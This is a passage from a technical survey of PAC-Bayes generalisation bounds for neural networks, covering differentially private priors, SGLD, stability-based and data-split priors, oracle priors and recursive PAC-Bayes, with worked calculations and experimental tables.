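The information that separates the two cases is lost when a worst-case limit replaces the actual KL divergence. Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025), in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, kept that information by using an exact formula from statistical mechanics. The divergence of the Gibbs posterior from its base distribution is

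the integral, over t from 0 to τ, of [ mean training error at t − mean training error at τ ].

This is the area between the curve of training error against inverse temperature and a horizontal line at the curve's final height. If a classifier drawn from the posterior makes no training errors, its true error is at most 2(A + L)/n, where A is this area. If the training error on random two-class labels stays near 50% until τ reaches n, the area is about n/2 and the limit is 100%. On true labels the training error falls much earlier, so the area is smaller. Low training error at small τ therefore indicates good generalisation at large τ.

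Maurer and colleagues obtained close upper limits on the test error for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and the limits stayed correct on random labels. The limits are not full guarantees, because practical algorithms only approximate the Gibbs posterior and the existing convergence theory is too weak to bound the discrepancy on real problems. To compensate, they used a heuristic calibration that compares the area for true labels with the area for random labels, whose true error is known to be 1/2.

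### Differential privacy and max-information

Dziugaite and Roy also kept the KL term, but changed the prior. They reasoned that a prior computed from the data reflects the distribution more than the sample if it hardly depends on any individual example. They made this precise with differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had introduced to protect people whose records are in a database.

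A randomised algorithm A is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set B of possible outputs,

Pr[ A(S) ∈ B ] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ A(S′) ∈ B ].

When ε is small, it is hard to tell from the output whether a particular example was in the data. Processing the output further cannot weaken this guarantee, as long as the data are not used again. A Gaussian prior centred on a privately chosen weight vector is therefore as private as the vector.

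The link to generalisation is a quantity called max-information, also due to Dwork and colleagues. Let S′ now be a fresh sample, independent of S. The β-approximate max-information of A is the smallest k such that, for every event E concerning a sample and an output,

Pr[ (S, A(S)) ∈ E ] ≤ e^k · Pr[ (S′, A(S)) ∈ E ] + β.

When we test an output on the sample it was computed from instead of a fresh one, an unwelcome coincidence becomes more likely by a factor of at most e^k. For example, suppose A memorises 50,000 random labels in ten classes, and let E be the event that the output classifies the whole sample correctly. E is certain on the memorised sample and has probability 10^(−50,000) on a fresh one, so k must be at least about 115,000.

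Private algorithms have far lower max-information. Replacing all n examples one at a time changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(εn), so k is at most εn. That is too weak to be useful here, but the changes from different examples largely cancel out. Allowing a small probability β of failure, Dwork and colleagues proved that

k ≤ ε²n/2 + ε·√( n·ln(2/β)/2 ).

For n = 50,000, ε = 0.1 and β = 0.025, the limit falls from 5,000 to about 280.

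### The theorem for private priors

Dziugaite and Roy's theorem applies to any ε-differentially private method of choosing a prior P(S) from all n training examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, all posteriors Q at once satisfy

kl( r(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P(S)) + ln(4√n/δ) ] / n + ε²/2 + ε·√( ln(4/δ)/(2n) ).

In the proof, a sample is bad for a prior P if the ordinary PAC-Bayes inequality, with failure probability δ′, is false on it for some Q. A fresh sample is bad for P(S) with probability at most δ′, because P(S) does not depend on it. By the definition of max-information, S itself is bad for P(S) with probability at most e^k·δ′ + β.

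Setting δ′ = e^(−k)·(δ − β) makes this equal to δ. The term ln(2√n/δ′) in the ordinary inequality then becomes ln(2√n/(δ − β)) + k. Using the data twice therefore adds k/n to the bound, and substituting the limit on k gives the last two terms of the theorem. Dziugaite and Roy took β = δ/2, which they found almost indistinguishable from the best choice.

Training can still fit Q to the same n examples, since only the prior has to be private. A small ε reduces the direct penalty but leaves the prior less informed, which raises the KL term. The direct penalty includes ε²/2, so setting ε = 1 contributes 0.5 by itself, and the certificate can't be below 39% even with no training errors.

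### Choosing the prior with a noisy optimiser

Sampling from a Gibbs posterior is a standard way to choose a weight vector privately. Suppose the surrogate loss takes values in an interval of length Δ. Changing one example then changes the average loss r(w) by at most Δ/n, which changes exp(−τ·r(w)) by a factor of at most e^(τΔ/n). The normalising constant changes by at most the same factor, so a single draw from the Gibbs posterior is (2τΔ/n)-differentially private. This sampling method is a special case of the exponential mechanism, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar published in 2007.

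Ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit, so Dziugaite and Roy compressed the predicted probabilities slightly to keep them away from 0 and 1, which gave a loss between 0 and 4. With Δ = 4 and 50,000 MNIST images, a draw at τ = 1,000 has

ε = 2 × 1,000 × 4 / 50,000 = 0.16.

At δ = 0.05, the privacy terms are then 0.16²/2 + 0.16·√(ln 80/100,000) = 0.0128 + 0.0011, or about 0.014. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of τ. Its last column gives the certificate for a predictor with no training errors if the privacy terms were the only nonzero terms in the bound.

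| τ used for the prior | ε | Added to the budget | Equivalent KL divergence | Resulting certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.0002 | 12 | 0.02% |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.014 | 693 | 1.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.48 | 0.118 | 5,919 | 11.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.6 | 1.29 | 64,530 | 72.5% |

τ is usable only up to a few thousand. On random labels, the network begins to learn only at a τ of about 1,000, so a private prior with τ in this range comes from a very noisy training run.

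Drawing an exact sample from a Gibbs posterior over the weights of a network is intractable. Dziugaite and Roy used stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method that Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh published in 2011. It is SGD with Gaussian noise added at each step:

w ← w − (η/2)·τ·(gradient of the surrogate loss on a batch) + √η·(standard Gaussian noise),

where η is the step size. Under suitable conditions, the distribution of w approaches the Gibbs posterior as the number of steps grows and the step size shrinks.

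The theorem requires strict ε-differential privacy, which SGLD does not satisfy after finitely many steps. Earlier analyses had shown that SGLD satisfies a weaker definition, which allows the ratio limit to fail with a small probability. Dziugaite and Roy considered the resulting trade-off between privacy and accuracy too poor, because these analyses do not use SGLD's convergence to a private distribution.

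They argued instead that the prior's centre only has to be near a private one. Let w be the centre that SGLD returns and w* an exact draw from the Gibbs posterior. Let a be the distance between them and b the average distance from w to a draw from Q, both in units of the prior's standard deviation. Replacing w* by w in the theorem then adds at most a²/2 + ab to the KL divergence. It is therefore enough for SGLD's distribution to be close to the Gibbs posterior in 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the root-mean-square distance between draws from the two distributions when the draws are paired to make it as small as possible. If that distance is small, then a is small with high probability, by Markov's inequality.

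The paper's explicit limit on b for a Gibbs posterior, √(2τΔ) + √(2/π), cannot be right for more than one weight. At τ = 0 the posterior is the Gaussian prior, and in d dimensions a draw from it lies about √d standard deviations from the centre. Replacing √(2/π) with √d corrects the limit, and the argument still works, but sampling must be much more accurate in a large network. For the MNIST network √d is around 1,000, so an error of one standard deviation in the whole weight vector could add about 1,000 to the KL divergence, or 0.02 to the budget.

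Dziugaite and Roy's argument assumes that SGLD can get as close as desired to the Gibbs posterior in 2-Wasserstein distance, in a number of steps that grows only polynomially as the permitted distance shrinks. Related theorems exist under technical conditions on the loss, but their constants may grow exponentially with τ. Nobody can measure the distance in a training run, so the numbers below are guarantees only if SGLD had nearly converged.

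### The experiments with private priors

In training, SGLD first ran at a small τ to find a centre w₀ for the prior, a Gaussian with the same variance for every weight. It then continued at a larger τ, with a penalty for moving away from w₀, to approximate a Gibbs posterior relative to that prior.

The main comparison used a synthetic data set of only 50 training examples, each with four inputs and a label determined by a linear rule. The network had one hidden layer of 100 units. On random labels it began to overfit as τ approached the number of examples, and the Lever bound became vacuous at that point and stayed vacuous for larger τ. The private bound, with a prior found at τ = 1, continued to follow the error on true labels beyond that point. It loosened again at very large τ, where the estimate of the KL term became poor. With so few examples, the terms other than the KL divergence add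 up to 0.17 at δ = 0.05, so the bound cannot certify an error below 16%.

On MNIST with all ten digits, Dziugaite and Roy evaluated the private bound at only four settings, all with a prior found at τ = 1,000.

| τ of the posterior | Test error | Certificate, private prior | Lever bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 30,000 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.65 | 1 |
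| 300,000 | printed as 4 | 1 | 1 |

The test error in the last row is a misprint, since an error rate can't exceed 1. The same number appears in Dziugaite's thesis. A value of 0.04 would fit the trend.

The Lever bound is vacuous at τ = 30,000, even though this τ is smaller than the number of images, probably because the loss ranges over an interval of length 4. Rescaling the loss to an interval of length 1 turns a τ of 30,000 into 120,000, and the right-hand side of the bound is then about 2.9.

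The private certificates are informative in three of the four rows, but they loosen as the classifier improves. From the first row to the third, the test error halves while the certificate triples. Dziugaite and Roy describe the privacy penalty as about 1%, which is correct for the budget but understates the effect on a certificate when the training error is well above zero. At a training error of 12%, a budget of 0.014 would by itself raise the limit to about 18%.

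If the training error was close to the test error, the privacy penalty makes up about half of the total penalty in the first row and less than a tenth in the next two. The rest is almost entirely the KL term. Some of the KL term is an artefact of the calculation, because the KL divergence of a Gibbs posterior depends on its normalising constant, and underestimating this constant, as sampling tends to do, inflates the divergence.

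None of the bounds fell below the measured test error in any experiment. Dziugaite and Roy took this as a sign that SGLD had converged well enough, but noted that bounds this loose could hide the effects of poor convergence.

### Entropy-SGD optimises its own prior

A companion paper used the same theory to diagnose an existing training method. Pratik Chaudhari and colleagues had proposed Entropy-SGD in 2017 as a way of finding flat minima. In place of the loss at w, it optimises the local entropy

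F(w) = ln ∫ exp( −τ·r(v) − (τγ/2)·‖v − w‖² ) dv,

which is large when a wide region around w has low empirical risk. The constant γ sets the width of the region.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Entropy-SGD optimizes the prior of a PAC-Bayes bound*, showed that the local entropy is a PAC-Bayes bound in another form. Let P be a Gaussian centred on w with variance 1/(τγ), and let Z be the average of exp(−τ·r) over P. The Gibbs posterior Q relative to P satisfies

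r(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/τ = −(ln Z)/τ.

The left-hand side is, up to constants, a linear version of the PAC-Bayes bound, and Q is the posterior that minimises it for this P. On the right, ln Z equals the local entropy F(w) plus a constant. Raising the local entropy therefore lowers the bound, and Entropy-SGD does this by adjusting w, the centre of the prior.

The bound doesn't hold for a prior optimised on the training data, so it gives no reason to expect Entropy-SGD to generalise. In experiments, the available implementations quickly reached zero training error on random labels, and so did the corresponding Gibbs posterior. One cause was that Chaudhari and colleagues had divided the noise by between 1,000 and 10,000. With more noise, the same method did well on true labels without fitting random ones.

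To obtain a valid bound, Dziugaite and Roy added Langevin noise to the updates of w as well and called the result Entropy-SGLD. If it converges, w is a draw from a private distribution. They tested it on a two-class version of MNIST with 60,000 images and set τ to √n, about 245, which gives ε ≈ 0.033. The convolutional network had a test error of about 2%, and the bound was about 3%. On random labels, the method did not overfit even after thousands of passes through the data.

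The new bounds are well below the 16–22% that Dziugaite and Roy certified on the same two-class task in 2017, even though they use an older form of the private-prior theorem, with a privacy term of 2ε² instead of ε²/2. However, they leave out the error from incomplete convergence. Dziugaite and Roy ran SGLD far beyond the point where it seemed to have converged, but still called the bounds optimistic and presented them as what one might prove after a major advance in private optimisation.

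Privacy also reduced accuracy. On ordinary ten-class MNIST, with the privacy penalty held to about 0.2%, the test error was 3–8%. Dziugaite and Roy put the method's test error at 5 to 10 times that of SGD. They suggested that differential privacy was too strict for this purpose and that a weaker form of stability might work better.

### Priors from the stability of the algorithm

Differential privacy limits how much the distribution of the output can change when one example changes. A simpler requirement is that the learned weights don't move far. Rivasplata, Parrado-Hernández and colleagues (2018) used this requirement in *PAC-Bayes bounds for stable algorithms with instance-dependent priors* to derive a bound that doesn't require computing the prior.

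Let A(S) be the weight vector that a deterministic algorithm learns from sample S, and let the posterior be a Gaussian centred there with standard deviation σ in every direction. The prior is a Gaussian of the same width centred on the average of A(S) over all samples that D could have produced. This average is a property of D, so the prior is legitimate, and the divergence is

KL(Q‖P) = ‖A(S) − average of A(S)‖² / (2σ²).

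The centre is unknown, but only the distance to it matters. Let β_n be the furthest that the learned weights can move when one of the n examples changes, taking the worst case over all samples. Rivasplata and colleagues extended McDiarmid's inequality, a standard result on functions of many independent variables, from numbers to vectors. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance is then at most

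√n·β_n·( 1 + √( ½·ln(1/δ) ) ).

If β_n shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the distance shrinks as 1/√n and the KL divergence as 1/n. Support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained with a penalty of strength λ on the squared length of the weight vector, meet this condition because their β_n is at most 2/(λn).

Rivasplata and colleagues compared this bound with an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound whose prior is centred at the origin, on data sets of 768 and 7,200 examples. On the smaller set, the new bound was tighter at almost every setting with a strong penalty. On the larger set, it was tighter only at some settings. It loosened as the penalty weakened, as expected, because the weights then depend more on individual examples. Two older stability bounds were vacuous at almost every setting. On the larger set, the setting chosen using the new bound had a test error of about 12%, much lower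 than that of the setting chosen using the origin-centred bound.

They left neural networks to future work because no useful value of β_n was known for SGD. At δ = 0.05, the KL divergence is at most about 2.5·n·(β_n/σ)², so keeping this bound below 0.1n requires β_n to be less than a fifth of σ. If σ is 0.05, replacing any one training example may move the whole weight vector by no more than 0.01, even for the worst possible data set. In a network with 471,000 weights, that is a typical change of about 0.000015 per weight.

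*Generalization of Hamiltonian algorithms* (2024) combines stability with a prior that can be computed. Its theorem allows the prior to depend on the sample and leaves the other steps of the PAC-Bayes proof unchanged. The proof requires a bound on the average of exp(f) over both the sample and a draw from the prior built on it. If the prior were independent of the sample, swapping the order of averaging would give this bound. The paper instead derives it from stability, including for a Gaussian prior centred on the output of a stable algorithm.

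### Private priors for larger networks

Most later work on deep networks avoided these conditions by building the prior on one part of the data and evaluating the bound on the rest. Alquier notes that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues split the sample to avoid having to check whether a prior was private. Privacy still had the advantage that all n examples can be used both to build the prior and to evaluate the bound.

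Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, returned to this approach with differentially private SGD (DP-SGD), whose privacy does not depend on convergence. DP-SGD shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, then adds Gaussian noise to the sum over the batch. The shortening limits how much one example can affect each step, and the noise hides that effect. The guarantee holds after any number of steps, although it weakens as training reuses the same examples.

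DP-SGD satisfies only the weaker definition of privacy, in which the ratio limit may fail with probability η. Earlier results on max-information for this definition held only for certain parameter combinations and gave no practical constants. Lampert and colleagues derived explicit limits on max-information and showed that no finite limit is possible unless β is at least nη. For strict ε-privacy, they also reduced the leading term of the older result from ε²n/2 to ε²n/8. In the MNIST example above, with ε = 0.16, this would lower the privacy term from 0.014 to about 0.004.

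They analysed the added noise directly to obtain still tighter limits for a streaming version of DP-SGD, in which every batch contains new examples. Taking more steps with proportionally smaller batches tightens these limits, but not limits that use only the privacy parameters. Lampert and colleagues used priors learned by DP-SGD to compute non-vacuous bounds for networks with up to 13 million trainable parameters.

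## 2020 to 2024: Learning the prior from part of the training data

The simplest way to keep a data-dependent prior valid is to compute the bound only on examples that were not used to learn the prior. This requires no privacy analysis or convergence assumption, but it leaves fewer examples for the bound. Researchers first split the data this way as a practical means of approximating a good fixed prior. Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds* that the split can give a tighter bound than any fixed prior, even one chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution.

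### How the split works

Build the prior P from n0 of the n training examples, and train the posterior Q on all n. Then evaluate the bound on the n − n0 examples that played no part in the prior:

kl( r′(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√(n − n0)/δ) ] / (n − n0),

where r′(Q) is the empirical risk on those n − n0 examples.

Q can validly be trained on the same examples used to evaluate it, because once the first n0 examples are fixed, P is fixed too, and the others are an independent sample on which the theorem holds for every posterior. Ambroladze, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor introduced the method in *Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2006) and acknowledged that training Q this way may look like cheating.

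The split helps if the KL divergence falls by a larger factor than the number of examples in the bound. In the 2017 experiments, the smallest network had a divergence of 5,144 on 55,000 images. If half of the images had been used to learn the prior, the divergence would have had to fall below about 2,570 to reduce the divergence per example.

### Support vector machines

Ambroladze and colleagues tested the idea on support vector machines. They trained one machine on n0 examples and centred the prior along its direction, at a distance η from the origin. They centred the posterior along the direction of a machine trained on all the data, at a separately chosen distance. The prior and posterior both had unit variance in every direction, so the divergence between them was half the squared distance between their centres.

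The bound depended heavily on the distance η. On Ringnorm, a benchmark with 5,920 training examples, a prior centred at the origin gave a bound of 21.2%. Using half of the data to learn the prior, with η = 1, raised it to 26.5%. Presumably the posterior lay so far from the origin that moving the prior by one unit hardly shortened the distance between them, while the number of examples in the bound halved. When Ambroladze and colleagues allowed ten values of η between 1 and 100, which added ln 10 ≈ 2.3 to the divergence, the bound fell to 10.9%.

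*PAC-Bayes Bounds with Data Dependent Priors* (Parrado-Hernández, Ambroladze and colleagues, 2012) compares the split with a second kind of prior that uses no separate data. This prior is centred on a multiple of the average of y·φ(x) over the distribution D, where y is the label (±1) and φ(x) is the input's feature vector. This average is unknown, but the sample average is close to it with high probability, and the bound includes a penalty for the possible difference. The bounds below are for δ = 0.01, with half of the training data used for the split prior.

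| Data set | Training examples | Prior at the origin | Split prior | Expectation prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits | 4,496 | 14.8% | 8.8% | 10.7% |
| Waveform | 4,000 | 19.0% | 15.1% | 13.3% |
| Pima | 614 | 39.0% | 41.1% | 35.2% |
| Ringnorm | 5,920 | 19.8% | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Spam | 3,681 | 23.0% | 17.1% | 22.1% |

Splitting the data worsened the bound only on Pima, where it left about 300 examples to compute it. On the larger datasets, the benefit of splitting outweighed halving the divisor, and the split bounds fell faster than the others as the training set grew. The expectation prior did best on Waveform and Pima but barely improved on a prior centred at the origin for Ringnorm and Spam, so its usefulness depends on whether a simple average points towards a good classifier.

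Parrado-Hernández and colleagues also changed the training to penalise the weight vector's distance from the prior's centre instead of its length. This lowered the split bound from 8.8% to 3.7% on the handwritten digits and from 11.0% to 4.6% on Ringnorm.

### The oracle prior

Dziugaite and colleagues asked what the best possible prior would be for a given training algorithm. They used a linear form of the PAC-Bayes bound. For a constant β between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ all posteriors satisfy

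R(Q) ≤ r(Q)/β + [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ] / ( 2β(1 − β)n ).

At β = ½, the right-hand side is twice the empirical risk plus 2(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n. This bound is usually looser than the inverted binary kl bound, but it is easier to analyse because its average over training samples depends on KL(Q‖P) only through the average of KL(Q‖P).

Let Q(S) be the posterior that the algorithm returns on sample S, and let P* be the average of Q(S) over all samples that D could produce. For any prior P,

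average of KL(Q(S)‖P) = I(w; S) + KL(P*‖P).

Here I(w; S), the mutual information between the weights and the sample, measures how strongly the learned weights depend on the examples drawn. It does not involve P, and the other term is zero when P = P*, so P* gives the smallest average bound. John Langford and Avrim Blum used this argument in 2003 for problems that some classifier solves perfectly. Dziugaite and colleagues call P* the oracle prior, because computing it would require knowing D.

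The distribution-dependent priors described earlier are all meant to approximate a prior of this kind. But even a perfect one leaves the term I(w; S). If the algorithm picks up random detail from its examples, knowing D does not help predict that detail, and the bound can remain loose.

### When a subset beats the oracle prior

The n₀ examples set aside for the prior, S₀, help to predict the posterior Q(S). The best prior that may depend on S₀ is the average of Q(S) over all samples that contain S₀ in the same positions. The average divergence of Q(S) from this prior is the conditional mutual information I(w; S | S₀), which measures how much the weights w depend on the remaining examples once S₀ is known.

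Whether this improves the bound depends on two quantities. The information rate gain is the reduction in information per example in the bound:

gain = I(w; S)/n − I(w; S | S₀)/(n − n0).

The excess bias is the average amount by which the error rate on the remaining examples exceeds the error rate on all n. It is positive if the network fits the examples in S₀ better than the others, because the bound then has to use a higher empirical risk. Dziugaite and colleagues prove that the data-dependent prior gives a tighter linear bound, on average, exactly when

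gain > 2(1 − β)·(excess bias) + ln(1/δ)·n0 / ( n(n − n0) ).

The paper's main text misprints the last term, but the appendix derives it correctly. The term comes from dividing ln(1/δ) by a smaller number of examples and is tiny for large data sets. With 60,000 examples, half of them used to learn the prior, and δ = 0.05, it is 0.00005.

The gain over the oracle prior is zero or negative if S₀ is a random subset or if the algorithm treats all examples alike. When examples are independent, knowing some of them never reduces the information that another carries about the weights, so the remaining examples each carry at least as much information as the average over the full sample. Random splits helped for support vector machines only because the alternative was a prior at the origin, far from the oracle.

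A positive gain requires that some examples influence the weights more than others and that the prior uses those examples. Dziugaite and colleagues put this as "not all data are created equal". In SGD, the most influential examples are probably the ones processed first.

### A worked example with 100 points

To show that the effect can be large, Dziugaite and colleagues adapted a linear classification problem from Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A few coordinates of each input contain a fixed vector u multiplied by y, so they determine the label exactly. Another D = 1,000 coordinates contain only Gaussian noise, with total variance σ² = 64.

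The algorithm starts from zero and makes one pass through 100 examples, adding (1/t)·yₜxₜ to the weights at step t. It then adds fresh Gaussian noise of variance κ to each of the 1,000 noise coordinates, which makes the classifier stochastic. The signal part of the final weights is the same for every training set, so the oracle prior matches it exactly. The noise part is a sum of the noise in the 100 inputs, each weighted by its step size, which cannot be predicted from the distribution alone.

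The mutual information has a simple formula in this model. Let v be the sum of 1/t² over the examples that the prior does not use. Then

information = (D/2)·ln( 1 + vσ²/(Dκ) ).

Write C for this information plus ln(1/δ), divided by the number of examples in the bound. With the best β, the average bound is

r + C + √(2rC + C²),

where r is the average error rate on those examples. It can never be below 2C.

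The paper prints κ = 4, which gives a lower limit of 0.32 for the oracle prior, but the paper reports about 1.1. The formulas reproduce all the reported results with κ = 1 and a signal strength of 32 instead of the printed 64, so the figures below use those values and δ = 0.05.

| | Oracle prior, no data | Prior given the first 24 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Examples in the bound | 100 | 76 |
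| v, the sum of 1/t² | 1.635 | 0.031 |
| Information, in nats | 49.8 | 0.99 |
| C | 0.53 | 0.052 |
| Average linear bound | at least 1.06 | at most 0.15 |

The bound based on the oracle prior is vacuous even though the classifier's average training error is below 3%. No other fixed prior can give a better bound. Conditioning on the first 24 examples reduces the divisor by about a quarter but removes 98% of the information. The gain is about 0.48, while the excess bias is below 0.03 and the last term in the condition is below 0.01.

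This is possible because the step size falls. The first example contributes 61% of the noise variance that the data add to the weights, and the first 24 contribute 98%. If all 100 steps had the same size and added the same total variance, conditioning on 24 examples would leave 38.3 nats for the other 76. That is 0.50 per example, slightly more than the 0.498 without conditioning. The bound would be at least 1.09, a little worse than before.

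The linear bound is what is vacuous here. At the same average divergence, inverting the binary kl would give a bound between 43% and 50% with the oracle prior, and between 9% and 16% with a prior based on the first 24 examples. A bound near 50% is almost useless when two labels are equally likely, so the conclusion still holds in a weaker form.

### Predicting where SGD will end up

Nobody can compute the average posterior given part of the data for a neural network, so Dziugaite and colleagues restricted both distributions to Gaussians with equal variance in every direction. The posterior is centred on the weights that SGD learns from all n examples. The best centre for the prior is then the expected value of those weights given the first n0 examples, the initial weights and the order of the data. The prior may depend on the initial weights and the order because both are chosen at random,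 independently of the data.

They approximated this centre as follows.

1. Draw the initial weights and a random order for the data, and call the first n0 examples in that order the prefix.
2. Run SGD through the prefix once.
3. Continue from there on all n examples until the training error falls to a chosen level. This is the base run, and its final weights w are the centre of the posterior.
4. Return to the weights from step 2 and continue on the prefix alone, as though it were the whole data set. This is the prefix run, and its weights are the centre of the prior.
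5. Evaluate the bound on the n − n0 examples outside the prefix, for each variance on a fixed list.

The length of the prefix run is also chosen from a fixed list, to bring the run's weights as close as possible to w. A union bound covers the choices of length and variance, and loosens the result negligibly. If n0 = 0, the prior is centred at the random initialisation, as in 2017.

The two runs need to share their first steps because independent runs of SGD can end at very different weights even on the same data, which would make the divergence very large. In a fully connected MNIST network, the correlation between the weights from the two runs increased with the size of the prefix. Dziugaite and colleagues concluded that most of the variability in SGD arises early in training.

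A second version estimates the ideal centre with a ghost sample, a fresh set of examples from the same distribution. After step 2, SGD continues on the prefix plus enough ghost examples to bring the total back to n. The resulting weights have the same distribution as w given the prefix, the initial weights and the data order, so they are an unbiased but noisy estimate of the ideal centre. The average squared distance from w to the weights of a single ghost run is twice that from w to the ideal centre, so using a single run overstates the divergence achievable with the ideal centre. Averaging several runs would reduce this error but would require a new ghost sample for each.

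Dziugaite and colleagues used ghost data to find out how much of the tightening comes from information about the distribution and how much from information about the particular examples. If the aim were only to certify a classifier, it would be better to train on the ghost data.

They measured the squared distance between the two centres, divided by the number of examples left for the bound. For the fully connected network on MNIST, the best prefix was more than 20% of the data. For LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, it was between 0 and 10% on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format. The best prefix was longer with smaller batches, perhaps because they make SGD more random. In all three settings, once the prefix reached 40% of the data, the prefix run came as close to w as the ghost run did, so the prefix provided nearly all the useful information that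 a ghost run could.

The best error bound on MNIST without ghost data was about 11%, compared with 46% for the best previously published bound on a comparable network. The 2017 bounds of 16–22% were for the easier two-class task and for posteriors that had moved away from the SGD weights, whereas here the posterior was centred exactly on the SGD weights. In all three settings, the best bound used some data to learn the prior.

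Training to a lower error made the bound looser. The longer base run evidently moved the weights in ways that the prefix run did not predict, and the extra divergence outweighed the lower empirical risk. The tightest bounds are therefore for networks that stopped training early, although practitioners normally train to the lowest error.

To see what a better choice of prior variances could achieve, Dziugaite and colleagues computed a hypothetical bound in which the prior had the ideal variance for each weight. These variances were chosen after seeing the posterior, so the bound is not a valid guarantee. The ideal variances improved the bound substantially when the prior used no data, but hardly at all at the best prefix lengths.

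### Optimising the posterior as well

In a final experiment, Dziugaite and colleagues used the prefix prior to train a network with a good guarantee, rather than to explain SGD. They centred the prior on the result of the prefix run. Instead of doing the base run, they chose the posterior's centre by minimising the PAC-Bayes bound with a surrogate loss.

On MNIST, with a fully connected network of 837,610 parameters, a prior centred at the random initialisation gave a test error of 11.6% and a certificate of 30.3%. When 70% of the data was used to learn the prior, the test error was 2.2% and the certificate was 3.1%. Assuming the training error was close to the test error in both cases, the divergence between posterior and prior fell from several thousand to less than 20, while the number of examples used to compute the bound fell only from 60,000 to 18,000.

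On CIFAR-10, the best posterior for ResNet-20, a convolutional network with 269,722 parameters, had an error of about 20% and a certificate of about 23%. The same network trained with plain SGD, without data augmentation or weight decay, had an error of about 16%. Pitas had obtained only vacuous bounds on CIFAR-10 with priors that used no data.

For all the networks tested, the error and the bound kept falling until the prior used about 90% of the data. On CIFAR-10, that leaves 5,000 images for the bound. With that many images, a certificate of 23% at an error of 20% requires the divergence between posterior and prior to be less than ten nats. So the posterior has hardly moved from the prior, and most of the learning happened in the prefix run. This certificate is close to an ordinary test on the last 10% of the data, and whether it improves on such a test is discussed later.

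### Using the excluded examples again

A prior built on 90% of the data is usually much more reliable than one built on 1%, but the bound does not reflect this difference because it depends only on the divergence between the posterior and the prior and on the remaining examples. Seldin describes this as a leak, because information about how much data supported a posterior is lost each time that posterior becomes the next prior.

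One partial remedy is to split the data in two and use each part both to learn a prior and to evaluate what was learned from the other part. *Cross-bounding* certificates of this kind appear in *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) and *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote* (2026), which both concern classifiers that decide by a weighted vote. In these certificates, each part of the data produces a set of voters and a prior over them. Every example then contributes to an error estimate, but each estimate still uses only one part of the data.

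Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, found a way to update the prior many times while still using the early examples in the bound. Divide the data into T chunks and let Q₁, Q₂, …, Q_T be a sequence of posteriors, each of which serves as the prior for the next. Q_t may depend on chunks 1 to t only. For a constant γ between 0 and 1, the risk splits into two parts:

R(Q_t) = [ R(Q_t) − γ·R(Q_{t−1}) ] + γ·R(Q_{t−1}).

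The part in brackets is an excess loss, the new posterior's risk minus a scaled-down version of the old one's. A PAC-Bayes bound with prior Q_{t−1} limits this excess loss, using all the data from chunk t onwards. The last part is again the risk of a posterior, so the same step applies to it, and so on down to Q₁. Q₁ is a posterior relative to a blind prior, so an ordinary bound on R(Q₁) uses all n examples, including chunk 1.

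Writing B_t for the certificate of Q_t and E_t for the bound on its excess loss, the recursion is

B_t = E_t + γ·B_{t−1}.

A loose certificate at an early stage loosens the final one only slightly, because each later stage multiplies it by γ. With eight stages and γ = ½, the first certificate has a weight of 1/128 in the last one.

Comparing two predictors in this way helps only if the bound can exploit their similarity. When both make mostly the same mistakes, their loss difference varies little, but the standard PAC-Bayes-kl bound does not become tighter when the variance is small. Wu and colleagues therefore split the loss difference into coin flips. For one example, with one network drawn from each posterior, the difference is −γ if only the old network is wrong, 0 if both are right, 1 − γ if both are wrong and 1 if only the new network is wrong. It equals

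−γ + γ·[at least 0] + (1 − γ)·[at least 1 − γ] + γ·[equal to 1],

where each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The binary kl inversion applies to each bracket separately and is tight when the condition is almost always or almost never true.

In 2019, Mhammedi, Grünwald and Guedj used excess losses relative to a single reference classifier trained on the first part of the data. This classifier has no prior in their method, so they can evaluate it only on the second part.

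### How much the recursion gained

Wu and colleagues compared the methods on ten-class MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, each with 60,000 training images. Each chunk was roughly twice the size of the previous one, so that the first posteriors moved into a good region using only a few examples and half of the data remained for the last chunk. With eight stages, the chunks ran from 469 images to 30,000. All the experiments used γ = ½, and every certificate holds with probability 96.5%.

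| Method | MNIST test error | MNIST certificate | Fashion-MNIST test error | Fashion-MNIST certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind prior | 33.5% | 45.7% | 38.4% | 46.4% |
| Half of the data for the prior | 37.1% | 40.8% | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| Same split, with excess loss | 15.1% | 19.2% | 28.5% | 34.2% |
| Recursive, 2 stages | 13.9% | 32.1% | 26.6% | 40.4% |
| Recursive, 4 stages | 10.9% | 20.3% | 21.3% | 29.3% |
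| Recursive, 6 stages | 10.1% | 16.6% | 19.8% | 25.5% |
| Recursive, 8 stages | 9.7% | 15.8% | 19.2% | 24.2% |

Each increase in the number of stages improves both the test error and the certificate. With two stages, the certificate does not beat the excess-loss method's, because the loose first certificate still counts for half. In the eight-stage run on MNIST, the certificate fell from 61.2% at the first stage to 26.7% at the fourth and 15.8% at the last. The divergence per example in the bound fell from 0.031 at the second stage to 0.0006 at the eighth, where the total divergence was about 18 nats.

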